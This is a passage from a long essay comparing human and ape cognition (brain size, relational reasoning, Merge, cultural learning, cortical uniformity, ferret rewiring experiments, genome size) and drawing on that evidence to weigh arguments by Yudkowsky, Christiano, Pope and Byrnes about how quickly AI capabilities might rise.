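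The theorem is only an analogy here, because it concerns how memory must grow with the length of the input, and both apes and humans have a fixed amount. People also run out of memory quickly. Hardly anyone can follow "The senator the chef the mouse saw attacked laughed", which has just two levels of nesting. The computer model is more relevant to brains, since it shows that adding a few items of memory can matter a lot at one point and little elsewhere.

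Researchers exposed a child and a bonobo, a close relative of the chimpanzee, to spoken English and a keyboard of symbols from the age of three months. When testing began at around age two, the child's utterances averaged 1.91 morphemes, the smallest meaningful parts of words, and the bonobo's averaged 1.15. Nine months later, the child's average had risen to 3.19, while the bonobo had not improved. The bonobo did understand the difference between putting water in the coke and putting coke in the water. But he had trouble with long requests and with ones that joined two objects, such as a request to give Kelly both the peas and the sweet potatoes. Cantlon and Piantadosi conclude that he was limited more by how much he could hold in memory at once than by his grammar.

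Slow learning is ambiguous evidence, however. An ape that has no concept of "the odd one out" will need more trials than a child who has the concept, even if both have equally good memories. Cantlon and Piantadosi recognise that researchers still need to test whether capacity causes these differences. They also describe the biological change as an increase in cortical density, which is hard to reconcile with the finding that our cortex is less dense than a chimpanzee's. Their theory would have to rely on the total number of neurons instead.

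It is also uncertain whether more neurons make an animal cleverer. Marhounová, Kotrschal and colleagues (2019), in *Artificial selection on brain size leads to matching changes*, showed that guppies bred for larger brains have more neurons, and such fish had already done better on several tests. Laboratory mice show no such link, according to *Endothermy, neuron counts, and other issues* (2025), which calls the evidence "ambiguous" even in primates, the most studied group.

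Cantlon and Piantadosi make no claim about differences between people, and a rough calculation supports their caution. Human brain size has a standard deviation of about 10%. If each standard deviation is a 10% step, the threefold difference between chimpanzees and humans is about 12 steps (1.1¹² ≈ 3.1), whereas few people are more than three steps from the average. Size could therefore explain much of the gap between the species but little of the difference between Einstein and an average person.

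### Sameness, and the baboons that measured variety

Penn and colleagues accept that apes and humans perceive and learn in similar ways, but argue that only humans can reason about relations between relations. For example, a pre-school child understands that a bird is to its nest as a dog is to its doghouse by comparing the roles these things play rather than how they look. They think humans need this ability for analogy, logic, and beliefs about things nobody can see, such as other minds and physical forces.

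Animals seem to pass a simple version of the test. The experimenter shows a pair of identical objects, AA, and the animal must choose BB over CD. If the experimenter shows a mixed pair, EF, the animal must choose GH over JJ. Chimpanzees, orangutans and a gorilla have done this, and baboons and pigeons have succeeded with larger sets of objects.

Penn and colleagues reply that an animal can pass such a test without a concept of sameness, just by judging how varied each display looks. They rely on an experiment by Fagot and colleagues, in which two baboons and two people learned a task using displays of 16 icons that were either all alike or all different. When the experimenters cut the sample to two icons, the people did almost as well as before. The baboons still did well when the two icons matched, but did no better than chance when they differed.

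Entropy, a standard measure of variety, explains the pattern. A set of identical icons has zero entropy, whatever its size. A set of *n* different icons has log₂ *n* bits of entropy, which is 4 bits for 16 icons but only 1 bit for two. A baboon that has learned to tell 4 bits from 0 will find it harder to tell 1 bit from 0, while sets of identical icons will look the same to it as before. A person who checks whether all the icons are the same doesn't have this difficulty with small sets.

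This is good evidence about how these baboons solved the task, but four subjects cannot show what a whole species can learn, let alone all animals. Penn and colleagues also used Wasserman's experiments with pigeons, and Wasserman thought they might have dismissed animals too quickly (*On possible discontinuities between human and nonhuman minds*, 2008).

Symbols are another complication. Chimpanzees do better on such tasks after learning tokens for "same" and "different", and children under four tend to succeed only if someone gives them a word for the relation. Cantlon and Piantadosi take this to mean that a symbol packs a complicated relation into one item, which leaves more room in memory. In *Taking symbols for granted?*, Lupyan (2008) accepts that animals do not handle relations as we do but asks whether external symbol systems might explain the difference. Gentner and Christie (2008)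 think that an inborn ability and a language for expressing relations strengthen each other. A child who notices a relation can learn its name, and the name makes the next relation easier to notice. In that case, a modest difference at birth could become a very large one by adulthood.

### One new operation for language

In *Why Only Us* (2016), the computer scientist Robert Berwick and the linguist Noam Chomsky made a more exact proposal for a difference in kind. They argue that a small genetic change gave our ancestors an operation called Merge, which combines two items into a unit and can then combine that unit with another item. Merge builds "Wendy ate marshmallows" by first joining the verb to its object, {ate, marshmallows}, and then joining the result to the subject, {Wendy, {ate, marshmallows}}. Repeating this step produces sentences of any length, each with a branching structure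 that a string of animal calls does not have.

Such an operation seems hard to acquire gradually, since a creature either can reuse its own output or cannot. The theory is also attractive because one small evolutionary change would account for an unlimited range of sentences.

Cantlon and Piantadosi object that a partial ability to combine words would already be useful for communication, so natural selection could have built it up gradually. They also cite an experiment in which people from the Amazon and the United States, along with macaques, learned sequences of symbols that fitted either a nested rule or a simple ordered one. People tended to choose the nested rule, and macaques used it only after extra training. Children with better working memory used it more. Crows and their relatives did at least as well as macaques, although bird neurons are arranged quite differently. These results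 are expected if nesting depends on capacity. But arranging symbols on a screen is very different from speaking a language, and Berwick and Chomsky could reply that the animals found some other solution.

### Toddlers against apes

People with modern brains lived for most of our species' history without writing or metal tools, which neither a larger brain nor Merge explains. Joseph Henrich, an anthropologist at Harvard, therefore emphasizes culture. In Harvard Magazine's *What Makes Humans Smart?* (2023), he describes human cleverness as the product of a shared "cultural brain". Almost nobody could invent a bow, a canoe or calculus alone, but a person can learn each of them from others and occasionally improve it.

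Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007) ran the best-known experiment on this subject, reported in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*. They gave the same tests to 105 children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. The children were old enough to do the tasks but too young for school or reading to have helped them. Some tests were about the physical world, such as keeping track of a hidden reward, judging which of two amounts was larger and choosing a tool that would work. Others were social, and required the child or ape to copy a demonstrated solution, follow a person's gaze or pointing finger, or work out what someone was trying to do.

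If humans simply have more general intelligence, the children should have won on both sets. They did not.

| | Physical tests | Social tests |
|---|---|---|
| Children | about 68% correct | about 74% correct |
| Chimpanzees | about 68% correct | between 33% and 36% correct |
| Orangutans | about 59% correct | between 33% and 36% correct |

Herrmann and colleagues concluded that humans have evolved special skills for learning from other people, and that we use these skills to acquire many of our other abilities. Michael Tomasello, one of the researchers, thinks cooperation came first. In his account, described in Discover's *The Long Journey to Complex Thought*, our ancestors began to look for food together and pointed things out to each other long before they had language.

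The primatologist Frans de Waal and several colleagues objected that the social tests were unfair. A human tested every participant, so the children, unlike the apes, were reading the signals of their own species. This could easily lower the apes' social scores without affecting their physical ones.

The age of the children matters too. Cantlon and Piantadosi mention a view that apes can do anything a human child can until the child is about three. The children were tested at two and a half, just before that age, so equal scores on the physical tasks do not show that adult humans and apes understand the physical world equally well. Humans might move ahead later because early social skill helps children learn everything else, as Herrmann and colleagues suppose, or because the brain's general capacity keeps growing in humans after it has levelled off in apes.

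Experience alone cannot explain the difference, because apes raised among people and taught for years do not develop human abilities. Learning from culture therefore requires a brain that can absorb it. It is unclear whether that brain has special mechanisms for social learning or just enough memory to follow a demonstration. In one experiment, some chimpanzees and capuchin monkeys learned the first two stages of a puzzle box by watching others, but only children learned all three. This looks like a limit on how much the animals could remember, although they may also have stopped because they had no interest in copying.

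### Genes that make more neurons

Genetics could help settle the question, since a bigger brain and a new mechanism might need different mutations. Most of the known candidate mutations affect how many neurons the brain produces. Before birth, progenitor cells divide to make more of themselves and then turn into neurons. One extra round of doubling before they turn into neurons produces twice as many, so a small change in timing has a large effect.

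The gene *ARHGAP11B* arose when DNA was copied incompletely in our ancestors, after they split from the ancestors of chimpanzees. Florio and colleagues put it into mouse embryos in 2015, and the embryos made more progenitor cells. In 2020 Heide and colleagues put it into marmosets, small monkeys whose cortex is normally almost smooth, and the fetuses developed a larger and more folded cortex. The researchers ended the pregnancies before birth, so nobody knows whether the animals would have been more intelligent. Another family of human genes, *NOTCH2NL*, keeps progenitor cells dividing for longer before they become neurons.

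*The case for DUF1220 domain dosage as a primary contributor* proposes a similar role for DUF1220, a short section of protein that the genome encodes many times. It hypothesizes that additional copies drove the growth in neuron number across monkeys, apes and humans. If so, the same process added neurons in all these lineages but went further in ours. *Intrinsic negative feedback as a limiting factor for the evolution* (2021) attributes the size of the human brain mainly to rapid fetal brain growth continuing into infancy, which required changes in the activity of only a few regulatory genes.

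All this evidence favours the bigger-brain explanation. But genes that enlarge the brain are easier to recognise than genes that change its circuits, because researchers can see a bigger cortex in a fetus but not a new way of reasoning. One exception is *SRGAP2C*, also a partial copy found only in humans, which affects the connections between neurons rather than their number. In mice, it slows the maturing of synapses and lets neurons form more of them. Even so, it does not seem to build a separate device for grammar or analogy, and Cantlon and Piantadosi say there is no genetic evidence for one.

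Ape brains may have stayed smaller than ours because of diet rather than design. Herculano-Houzel proposes that apes could not eat enough to feed more neurons, and that our ancestors escaped this limit by getting more energy from their food, chiefly by cooking it. AI companies are similarly limited by electricity and chips, but they can buy more of both.

### If enlargement was enough

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky used the growth of the human brain as evidence that investment in intelligence keeps producing gains. Brains roughly tripled in size over a few million years, and each further gain did not require enormously stronger natural selection. He credited better mental methods as well as size. Better methods would have made each additional neuron more useful, which would have made a larger brain more advantageous. If AI follows the same course, developers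 could make a working system much more capable by enlarging it and slightly improving its methods.

Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and the brain, agrees that the human brain is a scaled-up standard primate brain. He thinks evolution changed a few features, mainly brain size and the length of childhood, and that language accounts for the rest of the difference between humans and other primates. He compares this to the successive GPT models, which were larger versions of similar networks trained on more text.

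Yet Cannell expects much less than Yudkowsky from ever larger brains. He points out that whales and elephants had room for far bigger brains but seem to have levelled off at broadly similar numbers of neurons and synapses. He also cites DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla research on how to divide a fixed amount of computing between a larger network and more training data. The best approach was to increase both together, with about 20 words or word fragments of text for each connection weight. Cannell thinks that by this standard our brains are already too large for the amount a person experiences in a lifetime, so more neurons would add little without more experience to learn from.

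A participant in the same discussion doubted that anyone can convert a human life into units of training data, and a rough calculation supports his doubt. A brain has about 100 trillion synapses. If each counts as one weight, the Chinchilla ratio gives 2,000 trillion pieces of training data. Thirty years is about a billion seconds, so a person would need two million pieces a second to reach that total by age 30. Whether a person gets that many depends on whether a glance at a room counts as one piece or millions, and research on text gives no way to decide. The Chinchilla result is also about how best to use a limited amount of computation, so a larger network trained on the same data might still be better.

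If Penn and colleagues are right, enlarging an ape brain would only make it better at what ape brains already do. Enlarging an AI that lacked the missing mechanism would likewise improve it for a while, but it would then stall at tasks that require reasoning about relations. Language models have not obviously stalled. The best of them now beat the average person on the ARC-AGI-2 grid puzzles, and they write nested sentences although nobody built Merge into them. These results weaken the forecast about AI more than they weaken the theory of human evolution, because developers did more than enlarge the models, and the training text came from people who already had whatever mechanism humans have. A network might also have learned such a mechanism during training, whereas evolution had to build it into the brain.

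### If evolution was aiming at something else

The gap between apes and humans can suggest that AI progress will be sudden. Human brains are only three times larger than those of other apes, yet humans developed space travel, so a slightly better AI might similarly leap ahead of its predecessors. Paul Christiano answered this argument in his essay *Takeoff speeds* (2018).

Christiano argues that evolution selected chimpanzees for finding food, avoiding danger and getting on with other chimpanzees, not for producing technology. Humans are better at those selected tasks, but not overwhelmingly so. It is not surprising if a few simple changes to an animal greatly improve an ability for which it was never selected. Suppose a company spends decades reducing its cars' fuel consumption and ignores their noise. Further fuel savings will come slowly because the company has already found the easy ones,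 but the first engineer to work on noise may halve it in a month.

AI developers, by contrast, try to make their systems useful. If a simple change could make an AI far better at science, someone would probably have looked for it already, and weaker versions of it would have come earlier. Christiano therefore expects usefulness to rise fairly smoothly, even if quickly. He adds that evolution could not select for the eventual success of the species, because selection acts on individuals, who gain little from knowledge that mainly benefits later generations.

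He also argues that we can learn only so much from the ape comparison, as Grace argued about differences between people. If his explanation was fairly probable to begin with, the sudden human rise is only weak evidence that intelligence tends to improve in jumps.

The argument is weaker when developers do not train directly for the abilities they want. In the first and longest stage of training, a language model learns to predict text. Abilities such as translation and programming come as by-products, and some have seemed to appear abruptly as models grew. Companies then measure usefulness and train for it, whereas nobody ever tested chimpanzees on physics. But an ability that no one thinks to measure could still surprise developers.

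Yudkowsky instead took the same facts to show that skill at a narrow range of problems can bring with it a general ability that reaches far beyond them. Natural selection never rewarded anyone for building a rocket, yet people can build them. Christiano can accept this and still expect developers to notice the general ability while it is weak, because even a weakly general AI would be worth a lot of money.

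### If culture did the work

In 2023 the AI researcher Quintin Pope argued that humans advanced so quickly because of an unusual feature of evolution that AI training does not share. Nearly everything an animal learns during its life is lost when it dies. Its genes pass to the next generation, but they change very slowly. Once humans could teach their children a good part of what they knew, knowledge began to accumulate.

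He illustrates the difference with deliberately cautious numbers. If a brain adjusts itself twice a second and a generation lasts 20 years, a person's brain makes about 1.2 billion adjustments in the time evolution makes one. Even if only a ten-thousandth of what people learn survives them, culture gains about 120,000 steps in each generation. One adjustment to a brain and one generation of selection are not equal amounts of progress, but the ratio would still be large even if it were heavily reduced to account for this.

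AI developers use most of their computing to train one large network, and they keep the result. They use very little for an outer search over designs, the equivalent of evolution. So AI has no vast store of discarded learning to recover, and Pope concludes that the human rise is no reason to expect a similar jump. He does not rule out fast progress for other reasons, such as AI systems speeding up AI research or gathering their own training data, but he would judge those possibilities from evidence about AI.

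In *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, Magnus Vinding describes the move from no science to some science as a step from zero to one, which a species can take only once. He also observes that the largest change came between early humans and modern ones, whose brains were much alike. This is strong evidence that the human brain alone did not produce modern technology. It is weaker evidence about how large the remaining steps are, because an advance can be large without being the first of its kind. Nuclear power, for example, was a large advance even though people already had other sources of energy.

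Steven Byrnes, another AI researcher, raised a more direct objection to Pope's argument in 2025. Humanity worked out science and technology without a teacher, whereas language models first learned from text in which people had already recorded the results. An AI that could keep making discoveries, check them and build on them without human help would have something like the human ability to accumulate knowledge. Pope's comparison with evolution would not rule out a rapid rise in capability at that point, because he was describing systems whose developers supply the data and run the training.

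Copying could make the effect stronger in machines than it was in people. A person needs years to teach a skill and never passes on all of it, but a company can duplicate a trained network exactly. But AI systems start with humanity's accumulated knowledge, so they already have much of the benefit that culture gave our ancestors. How quickly they could add to that knowledge depends partly on how often they must wait for experiments, and better copying does not make experiments faster.

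## The neocortex: whether one repeated circuit does many jobs

In 1978 Vernon Mountcastle, a neurophysiologist at Johns Hopkins University, proposed that every area of the neocortex processes signals in much the same way, whether it serves sight, touch or planning. In his view, the areas do different jobs mainly because they receive different inputs and send their outputs to different places. The Information Philosopher's *Vernon Mountcastle* quotes him as saying that there is "nothing intrinsically motor about the motor cortex, nor sensory about the sensory cortex".

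If Mountcastle was right, evolution could add abilities by making more copies of a circuit that already worked. A researcher who understood the circuit in one area would know a good deal about the others.

### Six layers and a column

The human neocortex is a folded sheet, two to four millimetres thick in most places. Spread flat, it would make a square nearly half a metre on each side. Anatomists number its six layers from the surface inwards. *Patterning and Plasticity of the Cerebral Cortex*, by Sur and Rubenstein, describes where most of them send or receive signals. Layer 4 receives signals from the thalamus, a structure deep in the brain that passes on most of what the senses detect. Layers 2 and 3 send signals to other areas of the cortex. Layer 5 sends them down to older parts of the brain, such as the brain stem, and layer 6 sends them back to the thalamus. Layer 1 has few cell bodies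 and consists mostly of fibres.

When a light flashes, for example, the signal travels from the eye to the thalamus and then to layer 4 of the visual cortex. Layer 4 passes it up to layers 2 and 3, which pass it on to areas that help recognise what flashed. Meanwhile, layer 5 can send signals to the midbrain, which helps turn the eyes towards the light.

A *column* is a narrow plug of tissue that runs through all six layers. Mountcastle discovered columns in the 1950s by lowering a fine electrode into the part of a cat's cortex that responds to touch. When the electrode went straight down, the cells along its path tended to respond to the same kind of touch on the same patch of the body. When it went in at a slant, the responses changed as it passed from one column to the next. Most columns have no visible walls, so they are more like a repeated pattern in the tissue than a set of separate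 parts.

Anatomical evidence gives Mountcastle's view some support. Douglas and Martin (2004), in *Neuronal Circuits of the Neocortex*, reviewed studies of excitatory neurons, which make other neurons more likely to fire, and inhibitory neurons, which make them less likely to. They report that excitatory neurons have the same basic layered arrangement wherever researchers have looked, and that inhibitory neurons also have characteristic shapes and connections throughout the neocortex.

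Mountcastle later qualified his proposal. In *The columnar organization of the neocortex* (1997), he allowed that columns in different large regions may differ in the number and type of their cells, their connections and even how they process signals. He expected close similarity only within a region.

### Sending signals from the eye to the auditory cortex

Two areas of the cortex can look alike under a microscope without being able to do each other's jobs. To test whether one area could do another's job, Mriganka Sur of MIT and his colleagues routed signals from the eye to the auditory cortex of ferrets. Newborn ferrets suit this experiment because their brains are still at a very early stage of development.

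The method grew out of work on hamsters, whose history *Cortical GABAergic Interneurons in Cross-Modal Plasticity following Early Blindness* describes. Schneider had found that fibres from the eye grow into unusual places if a surgeon damages one of their normal targets at birth. Frost, in hamsters, and Sur, in ferrets, added a second operation that made a new target available. In the ferrets, the procedure worked like this:

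1. Soon after birth, the surgeons destroyed part of the superior colliculus, a structure in the midbrain that normally receives many fibres from the eye.
2. They also cut the fibres that carry signals about sound to the auditory part of the thalamus.
3. Fibres from the eye then grew into the auditory thalamus, which had lost its usual input.
4. The surgeons left the fibres from the auditory thalamus to the auditory cortex alone. The auditory cortex therefore received signals from the eye along its normal supply line.

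The normal auditory cortex contains a one-dimensional map of sound frequency, running from low to high like a piano keyboard. In *A map of visual space induced in primary auditory cortex*, Roe, Pallas and colleagues found that the grown ferrets had a two-dimensional map of the retina in its place, so that neighbouring points in the ferret's view activated neighbouring points in the cortex.

Most cells in the visual cortex respond best to edges at a particular angle. Cells that prefer similar angles sit together, and in some places the preferred angles are arranged around a point like the vanes of a pinwheel. In *Induction of visual orientation modules in auditory cortex*, Sharma, Angelucci and Sur (2000) looked for this arrangement in four rewired ferrets and three normal ones. They also injected a tracer that travels backwards along fibres and marks the cells they come from, to see which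 parts of the cortex were connected.

| | Normal visual cortex | Rewired auditory cortex | Normal auditory cortex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference for particular angles | sharp | equally sharp | no response to light |
| Pinwheel centres per square millimetre | 4.5 | 1.1 | none |
| Patches of connected cells, per injection | 12 | 12 | 4 |
| Regularity of the connections | high | intermediate | low |

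The individual rewired cells closely resembled visual cells, but their layout was only partly visual. Groups of cells with the same preferred angle were larger and less evenly spaced than in normal visual cortex, and the long-range connections kept some features of auditory tissue. In earlier recordings, each rewired cell also covered a larger part of the ferret's field of view and responded less well than normal visual cells, although Sharma and colleagues measured similar firing rates in both.

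The new input had therefore changed the circuit without making it an exact copy of the visual cortex. Sur (2015), in *Cortical Development*, points out that the fibres from the thalamus still overlapped widely. The precise map probably formed because the auditory cortex strengthened some of these connections in response to patterns of activity from the eye.

### What the ferrets could see

Laurie von Melchner, Sarah Pallas and Sur tested whether a ferret could use a visual map in its auditory cortex, and whether it would see the light or hear it as a noise. They rewired only one side of each ferret's brain, so the animal could learn about light and sound with the other side.

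Mind Hacks' *Lightning is always seen, thunder always heard* (2006) explains how researchers tested whether the rewired ferrets experienced light as sound. They trained the ferrets to go left when they saw a light on the normal side and right when they heard a sound, then showed a light to the rewired side. If the light had seemed like a sound, the ferrets should have gone right, but they went left.

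To check which part of the brain was responsible, the researchers also destroyed the normal visual relay in the thalamus on the rewired side, but the ferrets still responded to light. Those responses collapsed only after the rewired auditory cortex was destroyed, although the ferrets could still respond to sound. The rewired tissue therefore affected the animals' behaviour.

The ferrets could also use the rewired pathway to tell broad stripes from narrow ones, but they could not see stripes as fine as a normal visual pathway can detect. Telling stripes apart is much simpler than recognising another animal or judging how far away it is. Sur nevertheless concludes that the job of a cortical area depends fundamentally on the pattern of activity it receives during development.

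### Why hearing and sight are easy to swap

Makin and Krakauer (2023), in *Against cortical reorganisation*, draw a much narrower conclusion. They argue that the auditory and visual areas already had similar circuits, so the auditory area could apply its usual operations to an unusual input. The behavioural test mainly required the ferrets to notice a light, so it does not show that they used the new arrangement of preferred angles. Distinguishing stripes of different widths is harder, but it does not show this either.

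Von Melchner and her colleagues had suggested that the main sensory areas perform similar operations whichever sense they serve. So Makin and Krakauer's objection counts against the idea that a patch of cortex can learn to do anything, but not against Mountcastle's claim that sensory areas share a circuit. The experiments support that claim for hearing and sight, but provide much less evidence about planning or language.

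A better test would be to send signals from the eye to the prefrontal cortex, which is involved in planning. Marcus, Marblestone and Dean (2014), in *Frequently Asked Questions for: The Atoms of Neural Computation*, knew of no successful attempt since the ferret work, and Makin and Krakauer still considered the outcome open in 2023. Marcus and colleagues add that the ferret surgeons relied on chemical signals to guide the growing fibres, rather than connecting the fibres themselves, and that the visual and auditory areas share some of these signals. The same surgery might fail in the prefrontal cortex because the fibres could not reach it, even if the tissue there could have learned to process visual input.

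Transplants offer another test by moving the cortex instead of its input. Sur describes experiments in which researchers moved visual cortex from rat embryos into the area for touch. If they did this early enough, the transplant developed that area's typical "barrels", clusters of cells that each serve mainly one whisker. In other experiments, tissue moved from the back of the cortex to the front on day 12 of development could send fibres to the spinal cord, as frontal cortex does. Tissue moved on day 14 sent them to the midbrain instead, as cortex from the back normally does. Young cortical tissue can evidently develop in more than one way, but only for a short time.

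Genes begin to mark out areas of the neocortex before signals from the thalamus arrive. Sur and Rubenstein describe mice without a working copy of the gene *Emx2*, in which the future visual area takes on some molecular features of the touch area. An extra source of the signalling protein Fgf8 can produce a second touch area. This weakens the idea that the neocortex starts out uniform and that input alone divides it into areas. But it also suggests that evolution could add an area by changing a few chemical signals rather than inventing a new circuit.

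Makin and Krakauer report that babies often don't recover well from strokes, which counts against the idea that any healthy patch of cortex could take on any job. Some children who lose language areas on the left side of the brain do learn to speak normally, but they use matching areas on the right, which already help with language in other people. Poor recovery may not reflect a limit of the surviving tissue, though, because a stroke can also destroy the fibres that would have brought it new signals.

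Evidence from blind people is harder to interpret. The visual cortex of people born blind becomes active when they read Braille, and in one experiment, disrupting it with magnetic pulses doubled their reading errors. But pulses aimed at the visual cortex disrupted reading more than pulses aimed at the touch area, which should not happen if the visual cortex had simply become extra touch cortex. The effect may have spread to other areas or disturbed the readers' understanding of words.

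### How the areas differ

Marcus and colleagues collected evidence that the cortex is less uniform than it looks. Some of the clearest differences are between areas that process sensory signals and areas further forward that handle planning and movement.

| Feature | Sensory areas | Areas further forward |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 4 | clearly visible | indistinct in the motor cortex |
| Inhibitory neurons | about 75% contain the protein parvalbumin in the main visual area | the largest group, about 45%, contains calretinin in the prefrontal cortex |
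| Spines, the small bumps on which neurons receive most excitatory signals | far fewer in the main visual area | up to 23 times more in the prefrontal cortex |
| Main connections within a column | from layer 4 up to layers 2 and 3, and from 5 to 2 | from layer 2 down to layer 5 in the motor cortex |
| Excitatory synapses in repeated use | most weaken for a short time | some strengthen for a short time |

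Cell density also varies widely across the cortex. Sur notes that the main visual area of primates has twice as many neurons as other areas in the same space. Even within the touch area of rodents, the number of neurons in a column varies 2.5-fold.

Some of these differences are in size. A neuron with more spines can combine more signals without a new mechanism. Differences in the direction of connections or in how synapses behave could matter more. For example, a synapse that strengthens with use might help the prefrontal cortex hold information after the original signal has stopped. An engineer who copied only the visual cortex might not know to include such synapses.

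Marcus and colleagues therefore propose that the cortex contains many kinds of reusable circuit instead of one. Sensory areas might be rich in circuits for recognising patterns, and motor areas in circuits for ordering actions. Prefrontal circuits might perform *variable binding*, which means temporarily attaching a particular item to a general role. To understand "the dog chased the cat", a person has to attach "dog" to the role of chaser and "cat" to the role of the one chased, and be able to swap them to understand "the cat chased the dog". They describe their list as a preliminary guess, and for variable binding alone they give several competing ideas about how neurons might do it.

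Microscopy could easily miss such differences. Two neurons in the same layer may have the same shape but respond to different chemical cues when they form synapses, so areas that look the same may be wired by different rules. *Towards Identifying the Systems-Level Primitives of Cortex by In-Circuit Testing* (2018) takes a middle position. It hypothesizes that the cortex relies on a small set of basic operations, and proposes stimulating groups of neurons to test whether they can perform these operations.

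Cell atlases, which sort neurons by the genes they use, provide evidence both for and against a single repeated circuit. Tasic and colleagues (2018) compared the visual cortex of mice with a frontal area involved in movement. The two areas shared nearly all their types of inhibitory neuron, but most types of excitatory neuron occurred in only one of them. In human brains, Jorstad and colleagues (2023) found the same broad classes of neuron in eight cortical areas, though in different proportions, and the main visual area differed most from the others.

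In 2025 the MICrONS project published a map of a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex, with about 200,000 cells and 500 million synapses. The researchers had also recorded how tens of thousands of its neurons responded while the mouse watched videos. Neurons with similar responses were more likely to connect with each other, both within the main visual area and between it and neighbouring areas. This supports the idea that visual areas share a wiring rule. But the map doesn't cover motor or prefrontal cortex, where critics most doubt that the rule holds.

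None of these studies can rule out a common learning rule, because the same rule can produce different circuits when it receives different signals. For example, two artificial networks with the same architecture will perform different computations if one is trained on pictures and the other on speech. Different computations in an adult's brain are therefore compatible with Mountcastle's proposal. Areas that follow different rules before they have learned anything would be stronger evidence against it. The early differences in gene activity suggest that such areas may exist, but do not show how much those differences matter for learning.

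### From one circuit to one discovery

Jeff Hawkins, an inventor of handheld computers who turned to brain research, called Mountcastle's 1978 article "the Rosetta stone of neuroscience" in his book *On Intelligence* (2004). He took it to mean that every cortical region runs a common algorithm. The Information Philosopher objects that Mountcastle had claimed only that the columns process signals in a similar way. Hawkins's reading makes a stronger claim, because machines built from the same parts can follow different procedures.

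Andrew Ng, an AI researcher who helped start Google's deep-learning project, used the rewiring experiments to teach students about the possibility of "one learning algorithm". If the same tissue can learn to see or hear, programmers may not need to write separate software for each sense. *Vernon Mountcastle's Big Idea* similarly argues that human abilities appeared too quickly for a separate organ to have evolved for each, but that evolution could have produced them by developing one column and copying it thousands of times. The speed of human evolution is weak evidence for this, since our ancestors could also have become more capable by passing on more knowledge.

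Steven Byrnes, who in 2025 defended the possibility of a rapid rise in AI capability, makes the most developed version of the argument. He thinks the cortex and several other large parts of the brain acquire almost all their knowledge during life, using a fairly simple set of learning algorithms that nobody has yet fully worked out. Once researchers find these algorithms, they could build an AI that learns as people do, and Byrnes expects it would take little further research to get from an unimpressive early version to one far beyond human ability.

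A shared design would plausibly reduce the number of discoveries needed. If planning and vision depend on the same rule, researchers only have to discover it once. But finding that rule could still be harder than finding many separate ones combined.

Researchers have not agreed on what computation a repeated cortical circuit would perform. *Mapping the Matrix* (Douglas and Martin, 2007) traces the idea of such a circuit back to the anatomist Santiago Ramón y Cajal and remarks that, a century after him, very little was known about the details of cortical circuits. In 2014, Marcus and colleagues similarly complained that there was still no consensus about what a common cortical computation might be. This could be because no such computation exists, or because it is hard to find.

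Even a very short rule can be hard to find. A rule that takes 100 bits to write down is shorter than a typical sentence, but there are about 10³⁰ possible strings of 100 bits. A computer that tested a billion of them every second would take about 40 trillion years to try them all.

The work needed to find a learning rule depends on how much researchers can learn from rules that are almost right. A nearly correct rule may learn well enough to show them that they are getting closer. If a rule fails completely until every part is correct, its being short helps them little.

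### What fits into 750 megabytes

The size of the human genome, the complete set of DNA instructions, seems to limit how complicated the brain's design can be. It contains about 3 billion base pairs, or "letters", and each is one of four kinds. Choosing among four possibilities takes 2 bits, so the upper limit is:

3 billion × 2 bits = 6 billion bits = 750 million bytes

The human genome is about 750 megabytes, roughly the capacity of a compact disc. It includes the instructions for the liver, skin and the rest of the body, and much of the DNA is repetitive.

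In 2010 the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil used this limit to argue that people could work out the brain's design within a few decades. He estimated that the genome could be compressed to about 50 million bytes and that half of this, 25 million bytes, concerned the brain. He compared that to a million lines of computer code, which is shorter than many commercial programs.

The biologist P. Z. Myers replied that Kurzweil had misunderstood what the genome does. DNA affects which proteins cells make, and those proteins fold, interact and change how neighbouring cells behave. The cells then create the conditions for the next stage of development. Because DNA does not contain a plan of the finished brain, someone with the complete sequence would still need to understand this whole process to know what kind of brain it produces.

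Kurzweil answered that he had never proposed to work out the brain from its DNA, and had used the genome only to estimate how much information the brain's design contains. Myers's point still affects that estimate, because the length of a description depends on what its reader can already do. "Make a white sauce" is a complete instruction for a cook, but someone who has never seen a kitchen would need several pages. The genome can be short because cells and the laws of chemistry provide much of what is needed to build a brain. A programmer who wanted to reproduce brain development would have to write rules for the chemistry too, though one who wanted only the finished learning rule might be able to ignore most of it.

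The genome's limited size rules out a design in which it lists every connection in the brain. In *A Critique of Pure Learning* (2019), the neuroscientist Anthony Zador compares the size of the genome with the amount of wiring in the brain. If a brain has 100 trillion synapses, and identifying which of some 100 billion neurons each one connects to takes about 37 bits, a full list would need 3.7 quadrillion bits, about 600,000 times what the genome can hold.

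The genome must therefore contain rules for growing connections instead of a list of them. A rule such as "connect cells in layer 4 to nearby cells in layers 2 and 3" is short but can produce millions of synapses. A circuit that repeats throughout the cortex would take especially little genetic information to specify.

The genome is far too small to list every synapse, but it could easily describe a different circuit for each area of the cortex. A widely used map divides each half of the human cortex into 180 areas. If Kurzweil's 25 million bytes were shared equally among them, each would have about 139,000 bytes, enough for a short book of instructions. The genome's size therefore cannot settle the dispute between Mountcastle and his critics over whether there is only one such circuit.

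Even a small genome can account for a substantial part of what an animal can do. A foal can stand within hours of birth, too soon to have learned by trial and error. Zador sees the genome as a compressed starting point that evolution has tested over an enormous number of lives. In his view, this long search produced the rules for building a brain, and an engineer who starts with a blank network has to make up for the lack of such rules with more data, more training or a better initial design.

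### The circuits that guide the learning

A learning rule also needs a goal. A child who learned equally well from every sight and sound might study the pattern on the curtains and largely ignore faces, food and speech. Hunger, pain, curiosity and an interest in other people help determine what children attend to and which actions are worth repeating.

Byrnes divides the brain into two parts for this reason. In 2022 he estimated that about 96% of the human brain by volume belongs to a "learning subsystem", which includes the neocortex. The rest is a "steering subsystem", mainly the hypothalamus and brain stem, whose circuits the genome specifies in much more detail. When a person touches something hot, for example, the steering circuits produce pain and an immediate reaction, and the learning circuits gradually learn which objects to avoid.

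The share of the brain that learns is a poor guide to how much of the design effort would go into learning. A repeated learning circuit could take up most of the brain and still have a short description, while a few cubic centimetres of innate circuitry might contain hundreds of separate mechanisms that even a perfect copy of the cortex would lack.

Byrnes answers that an AI would not need most of these mechanisms. It has no body temperature to regulate, and many human instincts, such as a liking for sweet food, have little to do with doing science. Its developers could write a simpler set of goals and let the system learn the rest. But he makes an exception for the instincts behind kindness and concern for others, because an AI that lacked them could still become very capable, and their absence could make it dangerous.

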